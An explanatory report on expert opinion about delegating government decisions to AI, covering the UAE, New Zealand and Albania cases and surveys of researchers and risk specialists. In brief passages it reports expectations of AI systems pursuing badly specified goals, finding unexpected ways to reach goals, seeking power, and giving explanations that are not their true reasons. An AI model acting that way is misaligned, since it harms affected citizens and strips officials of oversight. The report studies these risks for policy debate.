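# Expert opinion on giving AI governmental power: what experts say and why they disagree

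## What does it mean to give AI governmental power, and who are the experts?

Giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system governmental power means letting it make part or all of a decision that a public official would otherwise make. This is usually called delegation, the term political scientists use when a parliament hands a task to an agency. Governments are trying AI to process taxes, check who qualifies for benefits and assess risks for law enforcement, and a few have announced plans that go much further. Experts disagree about how dangerous this is and whether the gains justify it. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the same phrase can describe both software that finds a file for a clerk and software that stops someone's pension.

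### A scale of delegation

One way to sort these arrangements is by what has to happen before a decision takes effect.

At the lowest step, the system only advises. In May 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched an AI customer-service agent that gives staff quick access to the information they need to answer the public, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). Staff still decide what to tell people.

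At the next level up, the system recommends an outcome and a person must approve it before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes systems that reach preliminary decisions in routine cases and pass ambiguous ones to staff. Such a system belongs at this level if an official has to sign the preliminary decision before it binds anyone.

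The next level up is automatic decisions that people can appeal. Under New Zealand's plans for its welfare reviews, software would suspend a benefit when the recipient does not answer in time. Nobody would approve the suspension first, but the recipient could contest it afterwards. Contestability here means that an affected person can challenge a decision and have it changed.

The top step is autonomous authority, which strictly covers every decision that takes effect without a person approving it. The New Zealand suspension is a narrow instance, since it has one fixed trigger and can be reversed. At the top of the scale, the system handles a wide range of decisions, chooses its own steps, and has no built-in process for a person to review the result. The nearest example is still an aim, not a working system. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic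 AI*, the UAE's prime minister speaks of AI that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention".

The second step is less secure than it looks. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for decisions in organisations, applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is control in practice, held by whoever has the information and the initiative. A system that chooses which options a manager sees and how the trade-offs are presented can therefore gain real authority while the manager keeps formal authority. Wuttke and colleagues make a similar point about public offices, where automation bias (the habit of accepting what the machine proposes) or a lack of staff can reduce human oversight to a formality. An official who has a minute for each file and no other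 source of information cannot properly check the decisions they approve.

The scale also doesn't measure the stakes. An automatic decision to renew a parking permit ranks higher than a recommendation to a judge about bail, though most people would worry more about the bail recommendation.

### AI holding authority and people gaining power through AI

Giving AI governmental power is different from power concentration, which occurs when a few people or organisations gain control through AI, whatever authority the AI itself holds. A ruler could concentrate power by using AI advisers to replace thousands of civil servants, any of whom might have refused an unlawful order, even if every system involved was still at the advisory step. Conversely, a ministry could let software suspend payments under a law that parliament passed without anyone gaining control of the state.

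The distinction matters for interpreting expert opinion because surveys often cover only power concentration. A respondent who fears an AI-assisted dictatorship could still support or oppose automating reviews at a benefits agency.

The two can also overlap, since whoever builds and maintains a system that holds authority has some control over that authority. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, argue that a democracy can lose accountability without any "open power grab", as successive software purchases displace human overseers. They see the technology companies as the beneficiaries. Either path could end in disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to steer the institutions that govern them.

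### Three current cases

**The United Arab Emirates.** In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to "agentic" AI within two years. An AI agent is a system that can take a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. According to the Dubai Media Office, he described the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopted agentic AI.

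The steps since then have been more modest. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, the Dubai Media Office reported. The same week, the government launched its first four agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. According to The National, all four help staff or speed up their work. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the national committee for the project, said that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. At the same event, officials set targets of 75% for his ministry and for the Presidential Court. By August, Huda Al Hashimi was describing the approach as "Human leads, AI enables" at a workshop for more than 100 federal officials, according to ANI's *UAE Launches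 Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In late November the government was still building capacity. Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, reported partnerships to help train more than 80,000 employees.

The target of one half has stayed the same through these changes of wording, but the April announcement gives no rule for deciding when an operation counts as converted. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas remained constrained. On his reading, the UAE could meet its target while staying in the lower half of the scale, but the prime minister's first description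 would require it to go higher.

New Zealand's Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency on 29 May 2026, and it became law with royal assent on 4 June, according to Parliament's page on the bill. In *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech objected that there had been no select committee hearings or public submissions, and said the law would take effect on 1 July.

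The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". The bill lets the ministry approve an automated electronic system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards. The planned uses are much narrower. In regular eligibility reviews, the system continues a benefit at its current rate if the recipient confirms that the ministry's information is correct, and suspends it if they don't answer by the deadline. It also processes certain medical certificates when nothing has changed, and removes a child from a caregiver's benefit at 18 unless the caregiver shows that the child is still a dependent student. Staff take over when a recipient reports a change, and they must look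 at some files first, such as when someone has declared no relevant change for three years.

Louise Upston, the responsible minister, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that automation would cover straightforward decisions that need no discretion, and that decisions would stay "open to challenge". Her release adds that automated decision-making is not generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It is debatable whether a rule triggered by a missed deadline is AI, but the case is relevant because the authorising power is not limited to one technique and the Ministry of Social Development wrote that it wanted to keep flexibility for future automation. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power. The ministry acknowledged that automation could stop people's payments, yet answered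 "no" when asked whether the bill created or amended a decision-making power with a significant impact on people's rights or interests.

Suspending payments by default can go wrong even without an error of machine judgement. Under an earlier 2025 law, the ministry suspended payments to some people who had replied, because it had not fully processed their replies before the deadline. It later apologised and backdated the money, but could not say how many people it had affected, according to the Otago Daily Times' *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error*.

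**Albania.** Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online service portal. By that September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, according to the government's own description, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Prime Minister Edi Rama then presented it as a cabinet member that would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as quoted in Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). This role sounded like the top of the scale, in a field that involves large sums of money.

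A year later, little of it existed. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) cites the head of Albania's procurement agency as saying that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform for the alleged offences. Even so, the affair illustrates the earlier point about who stands behind a system, since the people who build and run such software may take bribes even if the software can't.

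Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concern Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and therefore neither a minister nor a constitutional institution. It reasoned that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility stays with the official who legally holds that power, as 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) recounts. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not find the appointment constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to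 *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reported him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. Diella has no legal authority, so its influence in practice will depend on how closely officials follow its output once it works.

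### Delegation as a principal-agent problem

Political scientists and economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, and cannot fully monitor the agent's work. Legislatures delegate to ministries in this way, and ministries to contractors. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, and may want something different.

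Wuttke and colleagues extend this account to AI in public administration by checking which of the theory's standard assumptions still hold. Some do, since what the system does affects people's entitlements and officials often cannot see how it reached a result. Others need adjusting. A human agent may shirk out of self-interest, whereas an AI system, in their view, has no intentions and departs from the principal's goals because of biased training data, errors in the model or a badly specified objective. The theory also assumes that the principal sets the terms and can withdraw them. A government is less able to do so when it buys from an outside vendor and has let its own experienced staff go.

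From this they derive three tensions, which serve as tests of any particular delegation.

They call the first assessability, which means that the people in charge can understand how the system reaches its decisions. New Zealand's suspension rule passes this test easily because anyone can understand a missed deadline. A complex machine-learning model may fail it even when the administrators are trained.

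Dependency concerns whether the government can take the task back. With each year of automation, fewer people may know how to do the work by hand, so a delegation that was reversible in principle becomes too difficult to reverse. Albania's Constitutional Court required that institutions be able to suspend an AI system if someone might have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). But being able to suspend the system is of limited use if no one still knows how to run the tenders without it.

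The third test is contestability, or whether a person can challenge a decision and get it changed. A formal right of appeal may not be enough if the reviewing official simply accepts the system's output again.

Wuttke and colleagues expect "failure by success", in which early gains in speed and cost encourage wider use and the loss of control becomes visible only later. They tested part of this idea in an experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare approval and bail risk assessment. Some descriptions showed humans doing the work as they do now, some showed AI doing it with clear benefits, and others added a paragraph to the AI version about one of the three problems. Describing only the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also increased people's sense of losing control. When the text mentioned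 a problem, trust fell below its level in the human version, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

The experiment covers AI in government, which few surveys do. But it measures the public's reactions, not experts' judgement, and it cannot establish how often real systems have these faults. Participants read about AI's drawbacks as facts, but no version described the failings of human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge. Including those failings might have narrowed the gap.

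### Who counts as an expert

No single profession covers the whole subject. Machine-learning researchers build and study the systems, so they are well placed to judge what a model can do and how it fails, but most have no special knowledge of how a benefits office or a court works. AI safety researchers focus on misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its designers or users did not intend, and on whether people could detect and correct it. Their knowledge is most relevant to the upper end of the scale, where no one checks each decision.

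Specialists in risk and policy study how a technology changes institutions, including who gains power from it. Legal scholars know who may lawfully decide, what reasons a decision needs and what remedies exist. For example, Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law, which already deals with agencies that know more than the legislatures that created them and may drift from their original purpose. He looks there for rules on when delegation may occur and what process it must follow. He writes about using AI to govern AI, a narrower matter than welfare or tax, but his reasoning could apply to those areas too.

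Officials know the caseloads, the budgets and what happens when a letter goes unanswered, but they also have their own interests. A UAE minister whose appraisal depends on how fast AI is adopted, for example, has a personal reason to favor it. Officials also disagree with each other. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who both have experience in high office, called the UAE plan reckless and cited earlier failures of automated welfare in the Netherlands and Australia.

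### How expert opinion becomes evidence

In a survey, researchers ask many members of a defined group the same questions and report how the answers divide. The accuracy of the results depends partly on who chose to reply. In a canvassing, researchers collect answers from invited experts who are not a representative sample of any population, so the results can show the range of arguments but not how common each one is. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own, which shows where opinion settles after they exchange reasons. A joint statement shows that its signatories were willing to endorse one text, but not how many others would have refused. In testimony, one person gives a reasoned account to a parliament, court or inquiry, usually in answer to questions. The weight of testimony depends on what that person knows and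 how well the account holds up under questioning.

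## What do AI researchers say in surveys?

Several large surveys since 2019 have asked AI researchers what they think AI will do and what could go wrong. None appears to have asked whether a government should let an AI system decide who gets a benefit, wins a contract or goes free on bail. Some questions come close, such as whether researchers expect AI to do more good than harm, how likely they think humanity is to lose control, how much they worry about rulers using AI, and whether they expect anyone to be able to tell why a system made a particular choice.

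### Benefits, risks and the one top worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far, run from University College London (UCL). They listed people who had posted papers in AI-related fields to an online preprint archive since 2020 and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the results are based on 4,260 responses. About three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

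Of these researchers, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding shares were 57% and 28%. Part of the gap is indecision, since 4% of the researchers and 15% of the public gave neither answer. Among those who did, about one in ten researchers and one in three members of the public said that the risks outweigh the benefits. The researchers came from 92 countries, while the public survey covered only the UK, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences on major issues when they looked at UK-based researchers separately.

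The researchers and the UK public differ mostly over AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups' top three choices from a list of possible harms were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

The 87% were judging AI as a whole, so the figure is little evidence of their views on delegation. A researcher may expect great benefits from AI in medicine and still object to software that stops someone's pension. The figure also includes people who think the risks and benefits are evenly balanced, and they may still be seriously worried. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21.2% of the public.

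Government comes up more directly in the answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

A few categories relate much more closely to governmental authority. Missing human oversight of decisions accounted for 1.9% of answers, or about 70 people. One of them wrote: "Widespread delegation of important decision-making to AI algorithms with little human involvement." Another 3.0% named uncritical use, including one respondent who feared "blind use of AI", particularly "for deciding on social issues", and gave "AI for deciding on policy" and predicting crime as examples. Disempowerment, which the UCL team defined as a loss of human agency or meaning due to automation,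 accounted for 1.0%, and existential risk for 3.4%. A further 4.0% named alignment and control, including one who worried about "increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" when nobody knows whether the system shares our interests.

These answers show that some researchers think of delegation without prompting, but not how many others would worry about it if asked. If every respondent considered automated government the second most serious problem with AI, none would name it as their top worry, and the result would be the same as if nobody cared about it. In the UCL results, for example, only 3.8% named inequality as their one worry. Yet when O'Donovan and colleagues presented the statement to them, a large majority agreed that they worried some members of the public would be more negatively affected than others.

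The same caution applies to existential risk. Few researchers named it, and O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive in debates on AI safety. They take it as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come mainly from how people deploy it. Their data support the claim that most researchers think first of other concerns, but don't show that researchers consider the chance of catastrophe negligible. When another team asked researchers to estimate that chance, many gave a substantial probability.

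### Extinction or severe disempowerment

Katja Grace works with AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. She has led its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ* on the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers with papers at six leading AI venues answered that autumn.

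Each respondent estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues varied the rest of the question's wording and gave each respondent only one version.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
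| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The group that read about loss of control gave higher estimates than the group that read about AI advances in general, although the general wording includes loss of control. A broader outcome cannot be less likely than one it includes, so this inconsistency is a reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

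The latest survey wave began in December 2024, and its results were published in September 2026. Invitations went to 19,874 addresses, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. On the general version of the question, the median answer rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

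Researchers' views probably changed less than the doubled median suggests, since the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% once slightly more than half of them choose 10% or higher. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws its names from.

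The word "disempowerment" brings this question closer to governmental authority than a question about extinction alone would be. A respondent could reasonably count a future in which AI systems run the state for good and people can no longer take the power back. But the wording requires something permanent and as severe as extinction, which rules out almost everything on the scale of delegation, from the clerk's assistant to the automatic suspension of a benefit. The question also combines extinction and disempowerment in one estimate. A researcher who fears an engineered pandemic and one who fears a slow transfer of authority to machines may both write 10%, and nobody can tell their answers apart.

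In public debate, people often leave out the second half of the phrase. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public affairs broadcaster TVW, quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI. He described the median view in the AI Impacts surveys as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the respondents' 10% also covers futures in which everyone is alive but humans are no longer in charge. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, by contrast, criticises the framing of the question and cites the complaint that speculative scenarios draw attention from present harms such as discrimination.

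These estimates can be consistent with the UCL results. In the 2023 wave, respondents also imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The same person can therefore say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, name misinformation as the top worry, and put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

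### Rulers using AI, and AI with the wrong goals

In another part of the 2023 wave, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same share said this about dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and only the spread of false information (86%) and large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79%) scored higher. In the next wave, the shares for authoritarian control, dangerous groups and growing inequality were all between 69% and 72%, Portfolio reports.

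This question has more to do with the state than any other in these surveys, but the 73% measures fear of power concentration, not opposition to AI in government. Respondents may have been thinking of facial recognition and automated censorship, which a government can use without letting software decide welfare claims.

Still, the result is relevant to anyone planning to delegate government work to AI. If a government automates its tax office, police records and benefits system, a later government could use those systems for other purposes. We don't know how many respondents reasoned this way. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents may be concerned about a scenario because it seems likely or because it would be disastrous, and that the survey question doesn't distinguish the two.

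Fewer respondents in the latest wave were worried about scenarios in which the AI itself is the problem. 46% were substantially or extremely concerned about misalignment, meaning a powerful AI with badly set goals, which is the more direct danger when a system holds autonomous authority. This ranking fits the UCL answers, where far more respondents named people's misuse of AI as their top worry than named AI escaping human control. Researchers as a group seem more afraid of misuse than of AI acting by itself, though 46% is not a small share.

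They also take the underlying technical problem seriously. In the 2023 wave, respondents read a short version of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". At a public agency, this could mean that a system told to reduce overpayments cuts off people who are entitled to the money. Of the respondents, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

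### Knowing why a system decided

Some less famous questions from the same survey are more relevant to everyday government. One was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to "know the true reasons" for a system's particular choice. Grace and colleagues explained that this meant a correct account of the system's internal decision-making that humans can understand, not that the decision was right. Of the 912 people who answered, only 20% gave it better than even odds. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a 10% to 40% chance.

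This bears on assessability, one of the three tests of a delegation. The "user" could be a caseworker who has to defend a refusal, or a judge reading a risk score. If the system's stated reasons may not be its real ones, the caseworker can pass on an explanation but can't vouch for it, and a person who appeals may contest reasons that didn't affect the decision. However, the forecast covers state-of-the-art systems, not fixed rules like New Zealand's missed-deadline rule, and a ministry can choose a simpler model that its staff can understand.

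Respondents were somewhat more hopeful about 2043. The median answer was an even chance that at least some leading systems could by then be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Large majorities thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82.3%) and would frequently surprise humans (69.1%). Of eleven such traits, only "take actions to attain power" had a median below an even chance. An official who approves each decision might catch a surprising one before it took effect. If the system had autonomous authority, people would first learn of the decision from its consequences.

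The UCL survey measured how much AI researchers want AI systems to explain their decisions. Respondents chose among four statements, taken from a survey of the British public, that weighed explanation against accuracy. On average, the researchers cared less about explanation than the public did. So AI researchers doubt that users will soon learn the true reasons for an AI system's choice, and they also seem less troubled by this than the public. However, the two findings come from different samples, and neither question was about decisions in a public office, where the law may require reasons however accurate the system is. The UCL respondents were stricter about responsibility, with two thirds agreeing that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts.

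In the 2023 wave, the combined estimate gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the next wave, the date moved to 2042. These are not forecasts of when AI could replace officials, because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to set aside anything for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Much of the argument over AI in government is about whether people would accept a machine in a role of public authority even if it performed well, which the forecasts leave out.

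### Decisions made by AI, and trust in governments

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), asked more directly about AI making decisions. From May to June 2022, it polled specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. The analysis covered 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that it was "plausible" for the decisions of AI systems to lead, before the century ends, to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

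The survey predates ChatGPT, so its result is dated, but the respondents' objections are still instructive. Some said they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates serious concern about AI's negative effects. Others rejected the idea that AI makes decisions at all. They argued that what looks like a machine's decision goes back to the people who chose the training data, the design, the tests and where the system runs. Albania's Constitutional Court later reasoned similarly about Diella.

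The word "plausible" limits the result in the opposite direction, because someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% can still agree that it is plausible. The 36% therefore can't be compared with the probabilities in the AI Impacts surveys. The statement also doesn't mention who gave the system its authority, so it would fit an automated military command, a trading algorithm or a power grid equally well.

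The survey that focused most on governments is older still. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019. Each respondent was shown five of thirteen issues and asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" them over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

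Most issues scored around 2.5 out of 3. The top five were the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy, mass surveillance and preventing bias in criminal justice. Public authorities already used risk scores in criminal justice, so this is a rare case in which researchers rated something close to real delegation. But the item concerns unfair results, so a respondent who gave it a 3 might accept a fair algorithm that decides on bail alone, or might want no algorithms in the courts at all.

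Zhang and colleagues then asked how far respondents would trust various organisations to shape the development and use of advanced AI in the public's best interests. Here 1 stood for "not too much" trust and 2 for "a fair amount". Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. National governments scored low, and militaries lower still. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a 2018 survey. The public's rating of the United Nations was only 1.06. (Most of the researchers also strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons.)

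Low trust in governments could lead someone to either oppose or support delegating power to AI. People who distrust the state may not want it to have faster and less visible ways to exercise power, while people who think officials are corrupt or arbitrary may prefer a system that applies the same rule to everyone, as Edi Rama hoped Diella would. The trust ratings do show that many researchers would ask which government is delegating power before they judged the software.

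### Polls from autumn 2026

All of these surveys were finished before Albania launched Diella, and before New Zealand's welfare law and the UAE's target. Their respondents were judging a future possibility, and the AI systems they knew were less capable than today's. The newer polls are small, and none appears to ask about AI in government.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report from the Romanian technology site Playtech. Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. As in the larger surveys, most respondents saw the main dangers in how people might use the technology. Even a perfectly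 random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about humanity's downfall. It defined this as extinction before 2050 or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, so the question combines two outcomes, as the AI Impacts question does. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number. Because the newspaper only canvassed experts, the answers show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

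In a more recent poll of the public, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), written for the Associated Press. The question was about the government keeping AI in check, so the answers don't show how the same people would feel about a government that hands some of its own decisions to AI.

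## What do specialists in AI risk and policy say?

The surveys of AI researchers asked mostly about AI as a whole, while specialists in risk and policy have answered narrower questions. In late 2025, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study with 272 such specialists from 37 countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's estimates of how much harm each of 24 risks could do by 2030. One of these risks is that people delegate key decisions to AI systems. The estimates do not address whether a government should give AI any authority.

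### How the panel worked

To take part in the survey, experts needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. About 45% of those who named their type of employer worked at universities. Only 12 people came from government and 9 from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Four out of five lived in North America or Europe. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues warn that these volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do.

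The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add their reasons. They could revise in October and again in November, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds.

The International AI Safety Report, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, had already catalogued threats ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. But Saeri and colleagues say few surveys had compared such risks with each other. They asked experts to rate 24 risks, drawn from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

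For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, under each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their present practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledges that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

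### What "catastrophic" meant

The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and three of them give an idea of how it worked.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
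| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

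An authoritarian takeover of a single country would usually count as severe under the definitions in the last column. Catastrophe requires democracy to collapse worldwide, or a regime that nobody can remove. Systematic civil rights violations against hundreds of thousands of people are also classed as severe, so a faulty welfare system that wrongly cut off half a million claimants would probably not count as catastrophic. The study's headline figures are about catastrophe, so they leave out most of what could go wrong when a public agency automates its decisions.

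The financial threshold for catastrophe is easier to reach. One panellist calculated that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a society that was flourishing overall. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who gave a risk a 15% chance of catastrophe could have been thinking of tyranny or of a large financial loss.

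### Power concentration

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. For power concentration, which the study calls "power centralization", the average was 18.0%, with a 95% interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. It does not measure how well such averages predict events. Among the five risks with the worst expected harm, only dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) had higher averages.

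The definition is broad, covering any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that spreads the benefits unfairly and increases inequality. Many of the reasons experts gave were economic. One noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index, now mainly AI companies, made up 38% of its value. Another expected large firms to squeeze out new AI laboratories by controlling computing power and distribution. A third imagined three AI corporations selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. None of these cases requires an AI system to hold authority itself.

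With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate for power concentration fell by roughly two fifths, to about 11%. The estimate for competitive dynamics, the risk that companies or states race to release unsafe systems, fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. Panellists gave two reasons why power concentration might be harder to reduce. The companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it, which reinforces their advantage. The safeguards usually proposed aim to make systems safer, which does little to promote competition, and antitrust cases move slowly.

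All 272 experts could also choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Power concentration came second, chosen by 23.5% of them, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If the choices had been spread evenly across the list, each risk would have been chosen by at most 12.5%.

### Delegated decisions and overreliance

Of the 24 risks covered by Saeri and colleagues, the closest to AI in government is "loss of human agency and autonomy". It includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common top concerns. With pragmatic mitigations, the average chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five. This risk was not one of those five, so its average was between 5% and 10%.

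Panellists interpreted the risk very differently when they rated it. One was thinking of people who use a chatbot as a therapist, and feared more suicides. Another was thinking of institutions and gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, falling only to 5% with mitigations because cheap safeguards seldom address a gradual loss of control. This expert held users mainly responsible and thought the remedy was for them to understand AI better when they delegate to it. Another panellist raised developers' rating to "primarily responsible", arguing that a system's design determines how much control people can keep, even before anyone uses it.

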